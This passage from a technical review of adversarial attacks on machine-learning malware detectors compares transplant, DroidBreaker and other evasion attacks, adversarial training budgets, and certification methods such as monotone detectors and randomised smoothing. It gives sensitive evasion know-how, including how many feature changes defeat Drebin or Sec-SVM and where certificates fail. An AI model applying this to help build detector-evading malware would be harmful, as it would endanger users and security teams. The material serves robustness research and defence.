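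In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) fixed faults in the released code for this transplant attack and re-ran the attack on 100 malicious apps. They counted features on a list of 10,000 and compared the attack with a feature-space search for the fewest possible changes.

| Average number of features changed | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change in feature space | 1.0 | 6.2 |
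| Transplant attack, planned | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Transplant attack, actual | 20.7 | 26.6 |

The planned figures already include the side effects the attack could predict. The surplus comes from extra code that a software tool added with each piece. It is about 16 features on one detector and 13 on the other, so it looks more like a fixed overhead than a multiple of the plan, although two averages are weak evidence for that.

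The count also depends on the detector's feature list. The transplant attack changed an average of 913.5 components per app, such as permissions, function calls and web addresses, but only 20 to 27 of the 10,000 features. Many of the other components would probably count as changes on the competition's list of 1.46 million features. The same altered app could therefore fall within a budget of 50 on a trimmed list but far outside a budget of 100 on the full one.

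Scano and colleagues' own attack, DroidBreaker, makes smaller edits. It evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 features for one and 6.2 for the other, the same as the feature-space search. Large side effects therefore come from the transplant method, and a defender can't count on them.

### How many altered apps still worked

An altered app is a threat only if it still runs and does what it did before. Scano and colleagues ran original and modified apps on a phone for four minutes each, with automated taps and swipes, and compared their calls to sensitive system functions. The table covers their attack and three earlier ones.

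| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without fatal errors | Same recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant attack, as released | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplant attack, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Li and Li's 2020 attack | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

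The first row covers the attack on Drebin; on Sec-SVM, the released code built no apps. The paper gives the number of repaired apps that passed the last check as 38 in its text but 32 in its table. For Li and Li's attack, Scano and colleagues could test only the altered apps that Li and Li had published, because the tool built none from the new data. The result agrees with Li and Li's own small check, in which three of eight altered apps ran.

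The team that ran these tests has a rival attack, and a difference in recorded calls doesn't prove that the malicious part of an app stopped working. The crashes, which affected 30 of the 50 apps from 2020, are stronger evidence. Scano and colleagues attribute DroidBreaker's four failures to the software tools they used and to apps that resist repackaging.

An evasion rate overstates the threat to a defender if some of the evading apps no longer work. AdvDroidZero, which only queries the detector, evaded Drebin with 84% of apps on one dataset. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the share of apps that still worked and get 48%. This is an estimate because it assumes that apps that evade detection break as often as the rest. The correction is much smaller for newer attacks such as DroidBreaker, which kept 92% of apps working.

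### How the training budget and realistic samples affect robustness

Developers also have to choose a budget for adversarial training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained more than 1,000 models with the Rubik framework to see how this choice affects robustness. They used neural networks, linear detectors and decision trees on two Android datasets, with two feature sets: 10,000 Drebin features and 379 RAMDA features. For adversarial training they used PGD or JSMA, which changes one feature at a time and is related to the 2016 attack, with bounds from 5 to 100 changes. They tested the models with the transplant attack and EvadeDroid, which uses only the detector's verdicts.

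They measure the benefit of training relative to an undefended model. If Rₕ is the robust accuracy of the trained model and Rᵥ that of the undefended one, the relative gain is

100 · (Rₕ − Rᵥ) / (100 − Rᵥ)

A detector that rises from 20% to 60% has a relative gain of 50%, while one that rises from 50% to 60% has a relative gain of 20%. Reporting only the final 60% would hide this difference.

Larger training bounds did not reliably make neural networks or decision trees more robust. On the RAMDA features, decision trees trained with PGD at bounds of 50, 55 and 60 had 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2% robust accuracy against the transplant attack. Chance variation in training may explain much of the dip at 55. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

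The main experiment also used the same bound for the training and test attacks, so both changed at once. A separate experiment kept the attacker's bound fixed and raised the training bound from 100 to 800, which brought little or no benefit and sometimes made the model easier to evade. Training on very large changes seems to be wasted effort when the attacker makes smaller ones.

A stronger training attack didn't reliably help either. Half of the 240 models trained with JSMA were more robust to the realistic attacks than models trained with PGD, which finds vectors with a higher loss. This weakens the reasoning behind PAD-SMA, whose designers wanted the training attack to get as close as possible to the worst vector.

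Training on realistic samples gave mixed results. A neural network that used the Drebin features and was trained against the transplant attack reached 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack but 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same design trained with JSMA, which ignores whether a real app could have the resulting vector, reached 59.3% against the transplant attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. With the shorter RAMDA feature list, training with EvadeDroid protected neural networks against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues found that protection against one attack carried over to another when both tended to change the same features.

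Training on realistic samples preserved most of the detector's ordinary accuracy. A linear detector's F1 score on the Drebin features fell from 86.1% to 72.6% after PGD training with a bound of 100, but only to 85.1% after training on realistic samples from the transplant attack. The realistic samples were slow to generate, however. Even with a shortcut that avoids building the apps, each one took about a second, and one pass over the training data could take 15 hours.

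### Small, large or no cap

A small cap on feature changes is appropriate for testing against an attacker who knows the detector well. DroidBreaker needed to change one feature on average against Drebin and about six against Sec-SVM, and a test that starts at 25 changes can't show this difference. Small budgets also distinguish between detectors that all fail at larger ones.

Whether a modified app still works seems to depend less on the number of edits than on how the attacker makes them. This weakens the usual justification for a small cap, which is that every extra change risks breaking the program. With knowledge of the detector, DroidBreaker modified 8.6 components per app. When it could only query the detector, it modified more than 300, and the apps grew by less than 1%. In each setting, 46 of 50 apps kept their recorded behaviour. Results from one tool and 50 apps per setting can't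 settle the matter, but they don't support a cap of 20 or 25 as a way to keep apps working.

The 2016 cap of 20 was instead meant to keep the altered app within the normal range of feature counts. Pierazzi and colleagues' experience suggests that a total is the wrong measure, because their apps looked odd when they gained many permissions, while other additions stayed within the normal range. Twenty new permissions might therefore look stranger than 100 new features of mixed types. Scano and colleagues reject the requirement that altered apps look normal, since malware has to get past a detector and a human analyst may never see it. They also point out that nobody has tested whether the transplanted apps look natural to human analysts.

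Their results on VirusTotal, which runs about 70 commercial scanners, partly support them. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones, but re-signing the originals alone had already lowered the figure to 22%. Bostani and colleagues disagree about the requirement, arguing that defenders can filter out crude additions, such as unused permissions, before classification, so an attack that relies on them overstates the danger. Scano and colleagues reply that such filtering is hard to do reliably and that no machine-learning malware detector does it yet.

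Side effects and incomplete knowledge are the best arguments for a large cap. Transplanted apps changed an average of 20.7 features against Drebin when the attack had planned five, so a test limited to 20 changes would exclude the average result. Bostani and colleagues found that, on the 10,000 Drebin features, realistic attacks succeeded most often at a bound between 50 and 100 for every combination of attack and model, so an evaluation that stopped at 25 would have missed the attacks' best results.

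Removing the cap lets a robustness guarantee cover more apps. An altered app can evade a detector only if its feature vector, including any side effects of the changes, does. So if none of the vectors an attacker could reach is evasive, no altered app can evade, however extensive the changes. Under a cap, this guarantee covers only apps whose total change stays within k. But an uncapped set also contains vectors that no working program has, so an evasion found there may pose no real threat.

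If very large additions look unusual, a detector can learn to flag them, and its score in an unlimited test will reflect this. But an unlimited test can also hide differences between detectors. In the 2025 re-test, sigma-binary with no limit evaded PAD-SMA and the mixture-trained network almost equally often, although their evasion rates had differed clearly at smaller budgets. Removing the limit does show the strength of detectors without negative weights, which may look mediocre at k = 10.

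## Exhaustive search and certificates, 2018 to 2026

When an attack fails, as sigma-binary did on 169 apps against the copy of PAD-SMA, an evasive version may still exist. A certificate proves that no allowed change to an app alters the verdict. The share of malware that a method certifies is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. The most direct proof is to try every allowed change.

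### How far enumeration reaches

If an app has 50 of 10,000 features, an attacker could add any of the other 9,950. There are 9,950! / (k! · (9,950 − k)!) ways to add exactly k of them, and this number grows by a factor of several thousand with each of the first few additions. The times below assume that one graphics card tests ten million vectors per second, a plausible speed for a network with two layers of 200 neurons.

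| Additions | Combinations | Time for one app | Time for 3,104 apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,950 | 0.001 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 49,496,275 | 5 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| 3 | 164 billion | 4.6 hours | 1.6 years |
| 4 | 408 trillion | 1.3 years | 4,000 years |

One machine could therefore measure robust accuracy exactly at k = 2 for a whole test set, and a cluster could do so at k = 3. At k = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10³³ combinations, too many for any hardware to check. Exhaustive search can handle a slightly larger k when the feature list is short. For an app with 50 of 500 features, checking every combination of five additions takes about as long as checking every combination of three on the list of 10,000.

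No study appears to have enumerated all additions for a malware detector, even at k = 2. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write down the exact problem of finding the fewest changes that get a malware vector past both detectors, but call it intractable and minimise a smooth substitute. Calling it intractable is fair at the budgets they tested, but a small exhaustive test would show how many evasive pairs their attack misses. It would also find pairs like the one in the section on gradient masking, where neither addition helps on its own.

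*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats the versions of an input as points in a graph, with a cost for each change. A search that visits versions in order of cost can stop at the first evasive one, because every lower-cost version has already failed to evade the classifier. Without further information, the search has to check as many vectors as the table lists. To skip some of them safely, it needs a proven lower bound on the remaining cost of evasion from each version, which is hard to get for a neural network.

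### Linear detectors

For a linear detector, sorting the weights replaces enumeration, because adding the absent features with the most negative weights first gives the lowest score at every budget. Suppose a program scores 2.0, any score above 0 counts as malware, and the three most negative weights among the absent features are −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5. Adding the first two features lowers the score to 0.4, so the program is still detected, and adding the third lowers it to −0.1, so the program evades detection.

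| Additions | Lowest possible score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Malware |
| 1 | 1.1 | Malware |
| 2 | 0.4 | Malware |
| 3 | −0.1 | Benign |

The third row is a certificate for k = 2 that covers all 49.5 million pairs, because no pair can sum to less than −1.6. The fourth row is an attack that succeeds at k = 3, so the smallest evasive change is three additions. Repeating this for every malware sample gives the exact curve of robust accuracy against budget, because the upper and lower bounds are equal.

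The shortcut fails when the attacker has to add features in bundles, as in the transplant attack, where each piece of benign code brings several features. Suppose the same program lacks features p, q, r and s, which have weights −0.6, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.5. The attacker can insert two of three available pieces of code, which add p and q, p and r, and q and s. An attack that inserts the most useful piece first adds p and q, lowering the score by 1.2. Either remaining piece then lowers it by only 0.5, because one of its two features is already present, and the program is still detected with a score of 0.3. Inserting the second and third pieces instead would have lowered the score by 2.2 and evaded detection.

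In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) choose the pieces for linear detectors in order of their effect on the score, which is fast but can miss some combinations of pieces. This hardly mattered in their tests, where the attack evaded both Drebin's linear detector and Sec-SVM on all the malware that the detectors had caught. A certificate over single features still holds, provided the budget counts every feature that the pieces add.

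### Monotone detectors

A detector f is monotone if adding features never lowers its malware score, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ has every feature of x. An attacker who can only add features can only produce such x′, so if the detector flags the original malware, it also flags every modified version. One run on the original therefore certifies all 2⁹⁹⁵⁰ versions. The measured detection rate then equals the true robust accuracy, and an attack can at most reveal a programming error.

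Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotonic detector for Windows programs using yes/no features from 1.1 million files. They worked mostly on the features, keeping about 100,000 of 200,000 and dropping those that an attacker could switch both on and off, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

They also recoded several features so that easy changes could only turn a 0 into a 1. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a file but can't forge one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. They replaced counts with thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files". A program can load the same library function in two ways. If each way had its own feature, swapping one for the other would turn a 1 into a 0, so a single feature covers both.

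The guarantee covers any number of changes of the kinds that Incer and colleagues judged easy. It assumes that removing an import or a file access is too difficult for the attacker. On files newer than the training data, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware with 1.0% false alarms, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% with 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 points the "cost of security". It reflects both the monotone constraint and the loss of features, because the ordinary detector kept features that the monotone one had to give up.

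Combining the two detectors recovers most of the loss on unmodified malware. Incer and colleagues flagged a file if either detector did, after setting both to lower false-alarm rates. In one configuration the pair caught 72.9% with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone detector alone caught 55.9%, and an attacker limited to the easy changes can't make those files evade detection. The other 17 points lack that protection. This is reasonable for a company that mostly faces malware whose authors haven't targeted its detector.

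Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, separate the two conditions behind the guarantee, that the attacker's changes never lower any feature and that the classifier is monotone in those features. They also prove the converse, that every robust detector amounts to a monotone classifier on some set of derived features. The detector's own verdict would serve as such a feature, so the theorem doesn't show how to find useful ones.

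The certified version uses 40 hand-picked numerical features, such as the number of sections and imported functions, that an attacker without the source code can't easily reduce. The guarantee covers any number of changes, so long as no new technique lets the attacker lower one of the 40. The paper reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, but no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The area was 76.2% for monotone boosted trees and 92.3% for boosted trees without the monotonicity constraint. This 16.1-point drop is a larger loss than a 13-point drop in detection may suggest, because guessing already scores 50%.

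On EMBER, a standard list of a few thousand Windows file features, the monotone constraint gave no advantage. All eight attacks failed on 73.5% of the malware when the classifier used monotone trees and on 75.0% when it used ordinary ones. EMBER includes the proportion of each byte value in a file, and an attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. A monotone classifier is therefore robust only if the attacker cannot lower its feature values.

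Neural networks can be monotone too. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts from a network on binary malware features with no negative weights, which is fully resistant to additions, then loosens the restriction to regain accuracy. The general guarantee is lost as soon as some addition can lower the score. Restricting only the last layer isn't enough either. When Herzog and colleagues did this to the Android network from the 2016 study, the transplant attack evaded it every time, and the network's F1 score also fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

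Their own detector, MalSets, puts the restriction where it limits the model less. A text model turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small unrestricted network turns that list into 200 signals. For each signal, MalSets keeps only the highest value across the app's features. The malware score is a sum of these maxima with non-negative weights. If a text-message permission gives a signal of 0.9, adding a hundred features that give 0.2 leaves it at 0.9. Added features can raise a maximum but never lower it, so they can't lower the score.

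Herzog and colleagues trained on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. Five attacks, each allowed to insert up to 100 pieces of benign code, never evaded any of their monotone detectors. The transplant attack evaded every detector without the constraint at least 95.7% of the time, except one at 64.4%. The constraint reduced the F1 score in every comparison:

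| Design | F1 without the constraint | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Two-layer network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

The loss arises because adding a feature to an app can never lower its score from a monotone detector. A benign app that contains every feature of a malicious one must therefore score at least as high. This appears to affect 32% of the malware when the detector uses the usual list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it reads every feature. A longer list therefore reduces the loss, although it gives an attacker more features to add.

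### Randomised smoothing for zeros and ones

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any detector, but only for small attack budgets. The defender runs the detector on many randomly altered copies of the feature vector and takes the majority vote. An attacker who changes a few features barely affects the distribution of these copies, so the vote shares can't change much.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) derives a certificate for binary vectors in which most values are zero. The detector classifies many noisy copies of a vector and takes the majority vote. The noise removes each present feature with one probability and adds each absent feature with a much smaller one. Suppose these probabilities are 60% and 1%, and an attacker adds one feature. That feature is absent from 99% of the noisy copies of the original vector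 and from 60% of the noisy copies of the altered one. Copies without the feature have the same distribution in both cases. In the worst case, every malware vote comes from these copies, so a malware vote share of p on the original could fall to p · 0.60 / 0.99 on the altered vector. The majority vote is still malware if p is above 82.5%.

The same calculation for more additions gives the vote share that the original malware must reach:

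| Additions to certify | Malware votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% |
| 2 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 99.0% |
| 4 | 99.95% |

The defender has to estimate the share of malware votes from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and 99% confidence. Certifying four additions requires at least about 8,400 copies, even if every copy gets a malware vote.

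They tested the method on networks that classify research papers by topic, using the words in each paper and the citations between papers. With the 60% removal rate and 1% addition rate above, the average certificate covered 3.4 added words or 10.0 deleted ones. Raising the removal rate to 80% gave 4.9 and 12.7, while flipping every value with 10% probability gave 2.0 of each. They did not test malware detectors. For an app with 50 of 10,000 features, each noisy copy at the 60% and 1% rates would keep about 20 of the app's own features and gain about 100 random ones. The detector would have to recognise the malware in 99% of such copies to certify three additions.

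Against an attacker who can only add features, the defender can use noise that only removes them. If the noise removes each feature with probability q, it removes all k of the attacker's additions with probability qᵏ, and the copy then looks like a copy of the original. A vote share of p therefore certifies k additions if p · qᵏ is above one half. With q = 0.9, this can certify at most six additions, and a copy keeps on average five of the app's 50 features.

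This type of noise can't usefully certify as many additions as the app has features. To certify 100 additions, q must be above 99.3%, and about 71% of the copies of a 50-feature app are then empty. The detector's output on the empty vector therefore decides the vote, so a detector that classifies the empty vector as malware would flag every app of that size, including the benign ones.

### A 2026 study with random tests and a certificate

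*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to 2,381 EMBER features of Windows programs, divided into groups of about 50. During training, the noise sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds small random amounts to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. The detector, a set of boosted trees, classifies each file by a vote over 50 noisy copies.

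Most of the reported results come from tests under random noise. With noise on 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed detector caught 99.6% of the malware and the ordinary one caught 87.0%. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise. Random noise will also seldom include the rare changes that fool a detector, which an attacker would search for deliberately.

The paper also tests both detectors on malware rewritten by a tool that changes a program's code but not its behaviour. The ordinary detector still caught 99.8% of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed one caught 99.9%. The paper concludes that such rewriting significantly degrades ordinary detectors, but this conclusion rests on the runs that added random noise to the rewritten files, in which the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 84.1%.

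The certificate is a separate calculation. It gives a radius R, and the verdict is supposed to hold for every vector within that distance of the original, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of votes for the winning verdict, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 50 unanimous votes and σ = 0.3, the radius R is between 0.28 and 0.30, and none of the radii that Giri and colleagues plot exceeds 0.30. Changing one binary feature from 0 to 1 moves the input a distance of 1, so the study does not certify robustness to even one added feature.

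Even the small radius is doubtful, because the formula holds for noise that adds a normally distributed amount to every feature, and this noise leaves most features unchanged. Suppose the underlying detector classifies a file as benign only when one particular feature equals 0.01, and the malware has 0 there. All 50 copies of the malware get a malware vote, so the formula gives a radius of at least 0.28. But an attacker can change the feature to 0.01, a distance of only 0.01. At the training settings, the noise leaves that value unchanged in 72% of the copies, so the vote becomes benign. Trees can come close to this behaviour with two splits, one on each side of 0.01.

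Smoothing can also work on a file's raw bytes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that RS-Del, which deletes random bytes, has a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes, but that many attackers can edit more than that. The 128-byte limit doesn't convert into a number of features, since one inserted piece of code may take thousands of bytes and change anywhere from zero to dozens of features.

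### Solvers and fast bounds

A solver can sometimes prove that no allowed set of added features evades the detector, even when there are too many sets to enumerate. The evaluator writes the detector as a set of equations and inequalities, with a 0/1 variable for every absent feature and another for each neuron that can be on or off. The solver then looks for the lowest malware score with at most k additions. If that score is still above the threshold, the sample is certified. The solver saves time by ruling out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work doubles with every neuron whose state the additions could change.

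Bounding each neuron separately takes much less computation than exhaustive search. For each neuron, the evaluator adds up the k most harmful weights and carries the results through the network. The bound is always valid, but it may be too pessimistic to prove a sample robust. Suppose the malware score is h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0.5, and any score above 0 counts as malware. The attacker can add one feature, either one that lowers h₁ by 0.6 or one that raises h₂ by 0.7. The lowest reachable score is 0.3, so the sample is robust. The bound assumes both changes happen at once and gives −0.3, so it can't certify the sample. The error can become very large in a layer of 200 neurons, each with its own worst features.

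Solver-based work on security classifiers includes *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), where "global" means that a property holds for every input, not just for test samples. Herzog and colleagues also mention PDF malware detectors with verified resistance to inserting pages from benign documents. Neither line of work appears to have led to a published count of certified additions for the Android or Windows feature vectors in the earlier sections.

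The closest test on binary malware features is Herzog and colleagues' trial of LSE-Forest, a 2023 decision-tree design that makes robustness easy to check. The design keeps different trees' thresholds for the same feature far apart, so a small change to that feature can affect only one tree and a checker can handle the trees separately. With binary features, two trees can't share a feature, so the detector had 11 trees on separate feature subsets. Although this detector's robustness can be computed quickly, the transplant attack evaded it on 100% of the malware it had caught.

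### Diminishing returns and greedy search

Greedy attacks, such as the 2016 attack, add one feature at a time and never reconsider. For some detectors, the result of a greedy attack also limits what any attack could achieve. Let F(A) be the drop in the malware score from adding the set of features A. F is submodular if each feature helps less, or at least no more, when other features are already present:

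F(A ∪ {e}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {e}) − F(B) whenever B contains all of A

If extra features also never reduce the drop, a greedy search that adds the feature with the largest actual drop at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible drop for the same number of additions. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) uses this classical result in attacks on image classifiers.

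The guarantee also limits how much any attack can lower the score, so it can certify robustness. If greedy search lowers a score by 3 with ten additions, no ten additions can lower it by more than 3 / 0.63, or about 4.75. A program that starts 5 points above the threshold is therefore robust at k = 10, and this can be shown without testing all 10³³ combinations. If greedy search had lowered the score by 3.5, the limit would be about 5.5, and the certificate would fail because that exceeds the 5-point margin.

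Real detectors rarely meet the submodularity condition. *AdvCat* (2022) and *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) use a weaker version for security data with categorical features. *AdvCat* proves that the attack problem is weakly submodular if the model is smooth enough. A ratio γ between 0 and 1 measures how nearly the condition holds, and the standard guarantee for greedy search becomes a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best attack's score reduction. With γ = 0.1 this is 9.5%, so the best attack might lower the score about ten times as far as the greedy one. In the two-feature detector from the section on gradient masking, changing either feature alone doesn't help but changing both evades detection, so γ and the guarantee are both zero.

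To certify a malware detector this way, an evaluator would need a proven minimum for γ over all the relevant feature sets, which may be as hard to get as the certificate itself. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026), a study of how few pieces of evidence must fail before a model changes its verdict, does not assume submodularity for neural networks and trees. It treats greedy search as a heuristic and compares it with exact search on small cases to measure how often greedy search overestimates the size of the smallest set. The same comparison at k = 2 or 3 would take little compute for malware detectors.

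### Certified changes against attack budgets

| Method | Additions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every combination of 10,000 features | 2, perhaps 3 | No published malware figure |
| Sorting the weights of a linear detector | Any number | Exact curve for each detector |
| Monotone trees, Incer and colleagues | Any number | 61.9% detection, 1.0% false alarms |
| MalSets | Any number | F1 of 38.4, against 48.1 without the constraint |
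| Smoothing, Bojchevski and colleagues | 3 to 5 on average | Research papers, no malware |
| Smoothing, Giri and colleagues | 0 | Radius of at most 0.30 |

The attack-based tests used budgets of 20 changes in 2016, 25 to 100 in the competition, and 10, 50 or no limit in the 2025 re-test. Enumeration and smoothing cover fewer changes than any of these budgets. They do reach the range where undefended detectors fail, since a typical successful attack against them in the re-test needed four changes. Certifying a hardened detector against three additions would be little evidence of robustness, because the typical attack on the mixture-trained network needed 30 changes.

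Only monotone detectors and exact attacks on linear detectors cover the larger budgets. Of these, only monotone detectors guarantee continued detection, and the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can remove a feature. Microsoft makes the same exception in its explanation of monotonic models, noting that an attacker would have to remove malicious features. Several of the attack-based tests allowed removals, so their figures aren't directly comparable with a monotone detector's. Herzog and colleagues describe removal as feasible in their threat model, but list it among their limitations as an open problem when the malware has to keep working. Nobody seems to have published a curve of detection against the number of removed features, which would show how much a monotone detector depends on whether attackers can remove them.
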